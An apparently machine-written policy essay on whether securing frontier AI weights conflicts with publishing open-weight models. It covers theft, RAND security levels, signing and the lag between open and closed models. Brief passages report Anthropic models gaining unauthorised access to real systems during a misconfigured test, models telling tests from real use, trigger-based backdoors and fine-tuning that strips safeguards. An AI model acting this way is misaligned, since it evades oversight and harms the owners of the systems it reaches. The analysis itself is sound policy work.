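# Do security requirements for frontier AI model weights conflict with releasing open-weight models?

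## Model weights, their theft and their publication

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model from a copy of its weights, so having the weights is, for most purposes, the same as having the model. Companies such as Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable of their time) on servers they control and sell access to the models. Many governments and researchers want such companies to invest more in weight security, meaning measures that stop others from stealing, copying or altering the weights without permission. Other developers publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download. People disagree about whether a government can require weight security and still leave developers free to publish.

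Part of the difficulty is that people support weight security for different reasons. Some fear misuse: a criminal or terrorist with a copy of a strong model could get help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, and no company would be in a position to refuse. Others fear that a rival state, which in American debates usually means China, would gain from one theft what a company had spent years building. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. These people ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority of all. The authors themselves stress both the billions of dollars of training investment that weights represent and the harm that stolen weights could enable. (Some of them work for firms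 that sell AI security services, as they disclose.)

Both fears also apply to publication. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of an earlier US government report on open weights, lists much the same worries as arguments for restricting publication: open models trained on biological data could make weapons easier to design, and "countries of concern" could build on the models that others release. Anyone who supports weight security for either reason therefore has some reason to worry about published weights, and supporters of open weights have some reason to worry about security rules.

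### What a holder of weights can do

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, consists of many simple connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored as files, which can be copied cheaply.

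An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests to the model). Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This omission matters for science but much less for misuse, because the weights alone let a person run and modify the model. Licences don't restrain people much either. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but someone allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

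If a person asks a hosted chatbot to write malware, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. Filters may also catch the request or the answer, and if the person keeps trying, the company may notice and close the account. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a person who has the weights can avoid all these protections. The filters are separate programs, which the person can leave switched off. There is no account to close, and the developer has no record of use to examine. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and the person can remove those by fine-tuning.

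Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. Developers use it to adapt a general model to tasks such as legal drafting or to languages with few speakers, and it takes far less computing than the original training. It can also remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for that purpose, and report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They believe enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through an API, and researchers have broken safeguards that way, but the company still runs the model and can withdraw the service.

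Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on national AI capability, notes that the company recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models need. That is a data-centre installation, well beyond a home computer.

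Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms. The most detailed official accusation is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US signals-intelligence agency, cybersecurity agency and federal police. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models over millions of requests. They write that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

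The advisory is a set of allegations, and some of its dates are imprecise. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. If the allegation about Kimi K3 is right, though, some of the ability of a closed American model ended up in weights that anyone can download. Stronger security for the closed model's weights would not have prevented this, because nobody had to break into a server.

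### Theft and publication compared

The immediate result of both theft and publication is that people other than the developer have the weights, but the two differ in most other respects.

| | Theft | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the weights | The thief, and anyone to whom the thief passes them | Anyone who can download them, including defenders, rivals and criminals |
| Does the developer consent? | No, and it may not find out | Yes, and it chooses the date and the licence |
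| Can outsiders inspect the model? | Only the thief and the thief's associates | Yes, though often without the training data |
| Can the developer undo it? | No reliable way exists | No, although websites can take down their copies |

Publishing a model's weights gives them to more people than a theft does, including every potential thief, but it isn't necessarily worse. A thief who keeps the weights private has an advantage over everyone else, and defenders may not know that the model has been stolen. Publication gives defenders the same model at the same time as attackers. How much this helps depends on whether defenders can act on it as fast as attackers can, which varies by field. For example, a software company can patch a flaw much sooner than a health service can stockpile a vaccine.

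Theft and publication also tend to involve different models. Bengio and colleagues note that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, which makes them more attractive to steal. A developer that intends to publish a model can test it beforehand, filter dangerous material out of the training data, or give access to a small group first. A stolen model may have had none of this preparation, because its developer was relying on filters and monitoring that stay on the company's servers. The thief also doesn't risk losing a reputation or licence, as a company would.

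Publishing model weights is about as hard to reverse as having them stolen. Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate what a developer gives up by publishing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run and share it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has released. This is a reason to wait in doubtful cases, but not forever, because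 the people who would have used the weights lose something in the meantime.

Known cases of publication also far outnumber known cases of theft. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Thefts may have gone undetected or unreported, however, since a competent spy agency would try to leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might prefer to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues also judge that current security may not hold against sophisticated attackers. Partly because of this concern, the research institute RAND has defined five security levels, each based on the strength of the attacker it should stop.

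### Benefits and risks of open weights

Research is probably the least disputed benefit of publishing weights. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not provide. Independent researchers had previously depended on what companies chose to show them, but after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, they could run safety studies on a near-frontier model. Someone is also more likely to find a model's flaws when more people examine it, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed.

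The economic argument for open weights is that newcomers can build on a strong model without paying to train one, which weakens the hold of a few rich companies. Developers can also fine-tune the model for languages and trades that those companies neglect. A hospital or ministry can protect its privacy by running the model on its own machines instead of sending its records to a third party. Local control also appeals to governments because access to foreign models can be withdrawn. In June 2026 a US directive led to the withdrawal of American frontier models from users abroad, including those in Britain. Against that background, *Sovereign by necessity* describes open weights as "a hedge that no producer government can switch off".

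A model's size reduces some of these benefits. An organisation that cannot afford 64 accelerators has to rent them, which puts its data back on someone else's computers. Size also reduces the risks, because cloud companies can check who their customers are and log what they do. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the danger of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If so, lone criminals are less of a concern than hostile states, which can buy their own hardware.

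Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it unmonitored, and nobody can recall the model. Bengio and colleagues treat these as the defining problems of open release. These problems lead to some less obvious ones. Attackers can study an open-weight model at leisure to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. If someone finds a flaw, the developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, so products built on the old weights keep the flaw. Even well-meaning users sometimes erode safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data. The lack of monitoring also makes the harm hard to measure. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as proof of safety.

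Weighing the two sides requires a baseline, and Bengio and colleagues discuss one called marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that is no better than others already available for download adds little. They also see a weakness in this method, because many releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add a large amount.

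They limit their overall judgement to models "not capable enough to be dangerous". For these models, they write, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, cite this judgement without the condition in a framework about frontier models, where the condition matters most. The *International AI Safety Report* does not support the broader reading, since it leaves open whether publishing the weights of a dangerous model could ever be worth it.

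*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restriction on grounds that do not depend on how large the benefits are. It holds that weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges, because they are files that anyone can send anywhere in an instant. It concludes that closing access moves the security problem to less visible places, and that governments would do better to control the hardware. The argument is persuasive for models already in circulation, but weaker for a model that nobody has yet published or stolen, because there is no outside copy to circulate in secret. How much this distinction matters in practice depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally good model.

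### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about weight security and open weights often run together three claims, which the sections below test separately.

Security requirements could conflict with open release if they cover published models, which depends on the wording of particular laws. A legislature could require every developer of a sufficiently large model to protect its weights, even if it plans to publish them, or could apply the duty only to weights that the developer keeps to itself. A similar choice has already come up in the United States over safety reviews. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, and argues for including them. Little about the programme is public, so its scope is uncertain.

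A duty to prevent the theft of model weights does not by itself imply a ban on publishing them. The argument that a model too dangerous for anyone to steal is also too dangerous to give away depends on why theft is wrong. If theft is wrong because it takes the weights without the owner's permission, the objection does not apply to owners who publish their own weights. If it is wrong because dangerous people gain dangerous abilities, publishing an equally capable model is wrong for the same reason, and on a larger scale. People who want weight security because they fear misuse or a rival state are mostly concerned with this second problem, which gives them a reason to favour limits on publication, but a law that forbids only theft does not impose those limits.

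The remaining claim is a political prediction that security duties make a ban on publishing weights more likely, even if they don't logically require one. Once a law treats weights as something to keep from foreign spies, advocates of a ban can cite it as an official finding of danger and borrow its definitions. In July 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others issued a joint statement defending open weights after reports that the US government was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. But those reports concerned foreign models, and *Sovereign by necessity*, which recounts the episode, does not trace the possible limits to any duty to secure weights. The episode is evidence that restrictions are politically possible, but only weak evidence about what would cause them. Still, a supporter of open weights could agree that a security law neither covers published models nor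 implies a ban on them, and oppose it anyway for fear that a ban would follow.

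## What weight security protects and what publication removes

Whether a security duty makes sense for a published model depends on what the duty protects. Most people who discuss weight security take their vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report examines what it would take to stop anyone, including a company's own employees, from stealing a frontier model's weights. It focuses on weights rather than a company's other secrets partly because weights are easier to guard. An engineer can steal a model's architecture (the design of its network) by memorising it, but a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and most work with the model does not require reading them in full.

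### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access, and each class can do everything the weaker ones can. It also lists 38 methods of attack in nine families. Four cover familiar digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, exploiting flaws in the system that controls access, and going around the main defences, for instance through a poorly guarded copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and ways into isolated networks; physical intrusion; compromised suppliers; and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Strong defences against one family do not make up for weak defences against another, so a bribed employee can still steal the weights from a company with excellent software security.

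Each security level matches one class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on guarded, monitored servers; encryption; outside security reviews |
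| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights; interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks; protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

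Each level is defined by the attackers it is meant to stop, and its measures are the experts' estimate of the minimum needed to stop them. The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the machines that hold it. That rate is enough for a great deal of text, but a thief would need more than 11 days of uninterrupted copying to take the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits also do little against distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

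The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A claim to have reached SL5 would therefore be hard to verify. RAND also does not specify which level a given model needs. Companies have begun to address this in their own policies. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's policy recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities.

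RAND's researchers left published models out of their framework, writing that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. They treat publication as a separate decision, which should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, drew the same boundary, calling open weights "a whole other situation". A legislator who adopts RAND's five security levels unchanged therefore gets a scale for protecting weights, but no guidance on which models' weights should be kept secret.

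### Where companies stand, and the cost of going further

Companies do not announce which security level they have reached, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups but not states. Some have adopted parts of SL4. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run and limits outgoing data, though it enforces the data limit in its network, whereas RAND calls for enforcing it in hardware.

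The same essay recounts several lapses at Anthropic, including one in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly reached the company's unreleased Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Nothing in that account suggests that the group copied the weights, but the attackers that SL3 should stop could easily get in through a contractor too. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment, notes that Anthropic's offline monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

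*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of SL5. It is a first draft, written with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, and it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Under their design, a company would develop its strongest models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. Researchers could not write and test code there interactively. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives carried by hand. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

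They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This requires an early start, because secure buildings and chips take years to develop. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* considers the data centres now under construction not on track to resist advanced state attackers. It adds that security features are cheaper to include at the start and that companies cannot always add them later. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, released its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as a draft in July, and the law firm Wiley suggests in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that government contracts could incorporate a final version.

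Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND study, doubts that companies will pay for this on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its models, and it falls behind if it spends heavily while its competitors do not. Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest over large language models. When leads are this small, a company may worry more about the time it would lose to security work than about the money.

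Little public evidence exists on how much strict security would slow developers' work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026, Anthropic said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. The public roadmap gives no figure for the loss.

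RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that organisations can now build SL5 facilities with proven technology. The newer conclusion covers only inference, the running of a finished model, so it does not contradict the earlier one. The proposed facilities have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response and accepts that they would not suit general use. They would be of little help to a developer that intends to publish its weights, because those weights are secret mainly during training and testing, when researchers most need to change code and move data.

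### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually divide their work into three aims: confidentiality (nobody gets the weights without permission), integrity (nobody alters them without permission) and availability (people entitled to use the model can do so). RAND's 2024 study covers only confidentiality. Thiergart and colleagues pursue all three aims, and Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposes that the law treat malicious modification of a model's weights, like their theft, as a critical incident.

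Publishing a model's weights permanently ends their confidentiality. It mostly improves availability, since no single company or government can withdraw the model. Integrity becomes more important because many more people run files they did not make. Someone could replace the official file on a download site or upload an altered copy under a similar name. An altered model might behave normally except when its input contains a particular trigger, and ordinary testing would probably miss this because the tester does not know the trigger.

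A digital signature protects against substitution. The developer first computes a checksum, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file, and signs it with a private key that only the developer holds. A user who downloads the weights computes the checksum again and uses the developer's public key to confirm that it matches the signed one. A checksum without a signature is weaker, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the checksum. Both methods are routine for software. The US security controls that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggest verifying programs by signature or checksum before they run, and the same check works on weights.

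An open-weight developer must keep the private key it uses to sign its models secret, even if it publishes everything else, because anyone who stole the key could sign an altered model in the developer's name.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If someone tampered with the model before the developer signed it, the altered version will still carry a valid signature. Users therefore also need provenance, a record of where a model came from and what went into it. Open Security Architecture, a site that compares security standards, lists verification of a model's origin and records of its training data among one AI-specific standard's additions to the general US controls. If a developer withholds its training data, outsiders have to take part of the record on trust.

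Open-weight licences commonly allow people to modify a model, including by fine-tuning it, so a change is not in itself a breach of integrity. But a modified model is a new file that the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the changes would have to sign the new version and state which model it came from, and users would have to decide whether they also trust that person.

People who use an open-weight model through someone else's servers cannot compute a checksum because they don't have access to the file. To address the equivalent problem in its own service, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company also began signing all the tokens that pass through its internal systems, which has already caught one rare, harmless glitch. Companies that host open-weight models could offer their customers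 the same kind of assurance.

### One model from training to release

These aims change over time for a developer that plans to publish its next model. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far, so that it can resume after a hardware failure. A late checkpoint is nearly as capable as the finished model, so a thief need not wait for training to end. If a checkpoint were stolen, the developer would lose its head start and its chance to reconsider publication, but not the long-term exclusivity that a closed company wants. Tampering might do more lasting damage. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists checkpoint poisoning, training data manipulation and weight theft as incidents that operators should have a plan for. If someone corrupts a checkpoint and nobody notices, the corruption may carry over into the published model, which the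 developer cannot recall. The developer can screen its training data for such attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

The developer will also make versions of the model that it never intends to publish. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two common kinds. A "helpful-only" model has no trained refusals, which makes it useful for safety tests. A maliciously fine-tuned model is trained further, for example on biological data, so that the developer can find out how dangerous an abuser could make it. This test is especially relevant to an open-weight developer, because anyone can attempt the same fine-tuning after release.

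Once the ordinary model is public, the helpful-only version needs less protection than the maliciously fine-tuned one. Stealing it would gain a thief little, because people can remove the refusals from the public model themselves. Stealing the maliciously fine-tuned version would spare a thief the skilled work and perhaps the hard-to-get data that went into it. The developer should guard that version for as long as it exists, and could reasonably delete it after the tests. A closed company can sometimes avoid making separate versions. According to rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in the filters around them. An open-weight developer cannot make users keep a filter, so it can make its public model safer than its private one only by changing the weights.

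A developer may also distill an open-weight model from a larger one that it has not released. The published model has some of the larger model's abilities, but nobody can recover the larger model's weights from it. The larger model therefore needs the same protection as a closed model of equal ability. Thiergart and colleagues would also guard its outputs, because a rival could use them to distill its own model. Unreleased models are not unusual. Anthropic told Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

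The developer's training methods can also stay secret after the weights are published. Outsiders may be able to infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights, as RAND noted in 2024, but they learn much less about how the developer trained it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five security levels to this kind of knowledge. Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

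Secrecy probably matters most to an open-weight developer during pre-release testing, before it has committed to releasing the weights. If the tests show that the model gives serious help with a weapon, the developer can retrain the model or delay or cancel its release, but these steps achieve much less if someone has already stolen the weights. Testing also tends to give more people access to the model, since outside evaluators and early customers may need to use it.

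Citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, so they evidently do not count these leaks as thefts. Both companies publish models, so the leaks show that even open-weight developers can lose control of what they publish and when.

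Tests can also fail to contain the model. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards for evaluation, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. An open-weight developer that tests its model without safeguards runs the same risk, so its security during testing has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can also miss dangerous abilities before release.

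Once the developer publishes a version's weights, it can stop guarding its own copies of that version against theft. It no longer needs to keep them in an isolated building or limit which employees can read them. Its remaining duty is to protect the release's integrity by uploading the right file, signing it, and securing both the signing key and the official download page. A mistake could be permanent, for example if an employee uploads the maliciously fine-tuned version instead.

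When the developer starts work on a successor, confidentiality matters again, and it matters more the further the new weights differ from what is already public. A thief who steals a small correction to a published model gains almost nothing, but a new version with much stronger biological skills deserves full protection from its first capable checkpoint. Customers who fine-tune the public model on confidential data, such as a hospital using patient records, should also keep the resulting weights private, because models can memorise parts of their training data.

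### What a security duty can require of an open-weight developer

The first of the three claims was that security requirements could conflict with open release if they cover published models. A duty to keep weights confidential is useless once anyone can download them. If a government applied such a duty to published weights anyway, developers could comply only by not publishing, so the rule would in effect ban open release. A duty that covers only unpublished weights lets developers release them whenever they choose. A plan to publish a model does not justify an exemption before its release, because the developer may change its mind after testing and may hold stronger models that it never releases.

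Such a duty could still make open release harder by raising its cost. A closed company can recover its security spending by selling exclusive access to the model, but an open-weight developer gives the weights away, perhaps only months after it started guarding them. At SL2 the burden is modest, because RAND's list is mostly current good practice that a competent company should follow anyway. At SL5 the expense could deter a developer from training a large model at all.

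The conflict is most direct for a project that wants to train a large model in public and post each checkpoint. Even a light duty to keep weights secret before release would forbid this if "release" meant only the finished model. A legislature could avoid the problem by counting each posted checkpoint as a release, which would end the duty for those weights. The project would then have little to keep secret beyond its signing key and any versions it chose not to post. However, it could not test the finished model before the public had nearly finished versions.

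## What preventing theft is worth when open models are close behind

Once a developer releases an open-weight model as capable as a closed one, thieves have little to gain from stealing the closed model's weights, and securing those weights has only delayed thieves' access to that level of capability. Open releases can therefore reduce the value of securing closed models, even if no law links the two. How much they reduce it depends mainly on the open–closed lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match a given closed model.

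### How far behind open models are

Bengio and colleagues put open models' lag at less than a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Others have measured it more closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index of general ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, builds a similar scale from benchmarks it selects itself, some of them private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, as does an Epoch study that Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent figures, using an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

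| Source | Open models and period | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
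| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 175 days at release |

Some of the spread comes from method. For each day in its study period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The stricter figure is more useful for judging what a theft is worth, since a thief keeps an advantage until an open model is as good as the stolen one.

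The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's, which the agency had fixed in advance. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, close to the 96% that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, against GPT-5.5's 78%.

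A likely explanation, according to Epoch AI, is that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar split, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The shorter estimates in the table therefore probably understate the lag somewhat, but public testing doesn't account for all of them. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from December in general ability and one from February in hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

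It is unclear whether open models are catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly between its two studies, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from the range of six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed developer makes an advance and narrowing as others work out how to reproduce it. They find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before, but they count only three eras, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

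The lag also grows every day until the next strong open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. Open models can take longer still to match a particular closed model. Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on about 9 June, and the higher-scoring K3.1 Pro came out 148 days later. The lag for Fable 5 was therefore about five months, unless another open model matched it sooner.

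### How close Kimi K3 came

Until the summer of 2026, American AI companies and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot AI then launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than earlier open models. In its announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that K3 still trailed two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and published a comparison that includes these results:

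| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (harder software projects) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, on a rating scale) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

In some of these tests, requests that Fable 5 refused went to a weaker Anthropic model, so the scores may understate what a thief could do with Fable 5's weights.

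Independent testers broadly agreed with Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its index, about level with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out, which matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The evaluator Arena ranked K3 above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a narrower skill, building the visible part of websites.

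K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests, in which the agencies switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

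K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it a way in, though the simulation had no active defenders. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar catch-up on the company's own long test, CyScenarioBench. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 followed within months.

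### What a thief gains from being early

Suppose open models match a closed model L months after its developer finishes it, and someone steals the weights s months after it is finished. The thief then has something the public lacks for at most L − s months. If s is larger than L, the thief gains nothing.

| Time of theft | Thief's advantage if L = 3 | Thief's advantage if L = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the model is finished | 3 months | 12 months |
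| After 2 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| After 6 months | None | 6 months |

If open models lag by three months, delaying a theft by three months achieves as much as preventing it forever. If they lag by 12 months, a thief who needs six months to get in still has the model six months before open models catch up. A short lag therefore weakens the case for very expensive security if the simple formula captures what the thief wants, but the formula leaves out several things.

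Published lags count from a closed model's public release, but a thief can take the model earlier. If a company tests a finished model privately for four months before releasing it, a published lag of three months makes L seven months. Some models are never released. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that companies may have stronger models than the ones outsiders can score, so the true L could be well above every figure in the first table.

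The formula also assumes only one theft. A spy with continuing access could take each new model as the company finishes it, and so stay about L months ahead of the public for as long as the access lasted. Even if L is only three months, security that keeps such a spy out protects a three-month lead on every new model.

A thief's computing power can raise or lower the value of a theft. A thief who cannot get as many accelerators as K3 needs may gain little from a stolen frontier model, while a state with large data centres could run thousands of copies at once and do a great deal in three months.

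Stolen weights can keep their value after an open model matches them if the thief uses them to build something better. A capable AI developer could train the stolen model further, particularly if it had also stolen the original developer's training methods. Less capable thieves may do better to wait for an open model, because open-weight developers often explain their work. For example, Moonshot AI promised a technical report on K3's design and training.

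Finally, L differs from one ability to another. In July 2026, someone could download K3 and get a model close to the frontier for office work, but it failed to produce working browser attacks. Benchmarks may miss other such gaps. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

### Criminals can wait, but rival states may not want to

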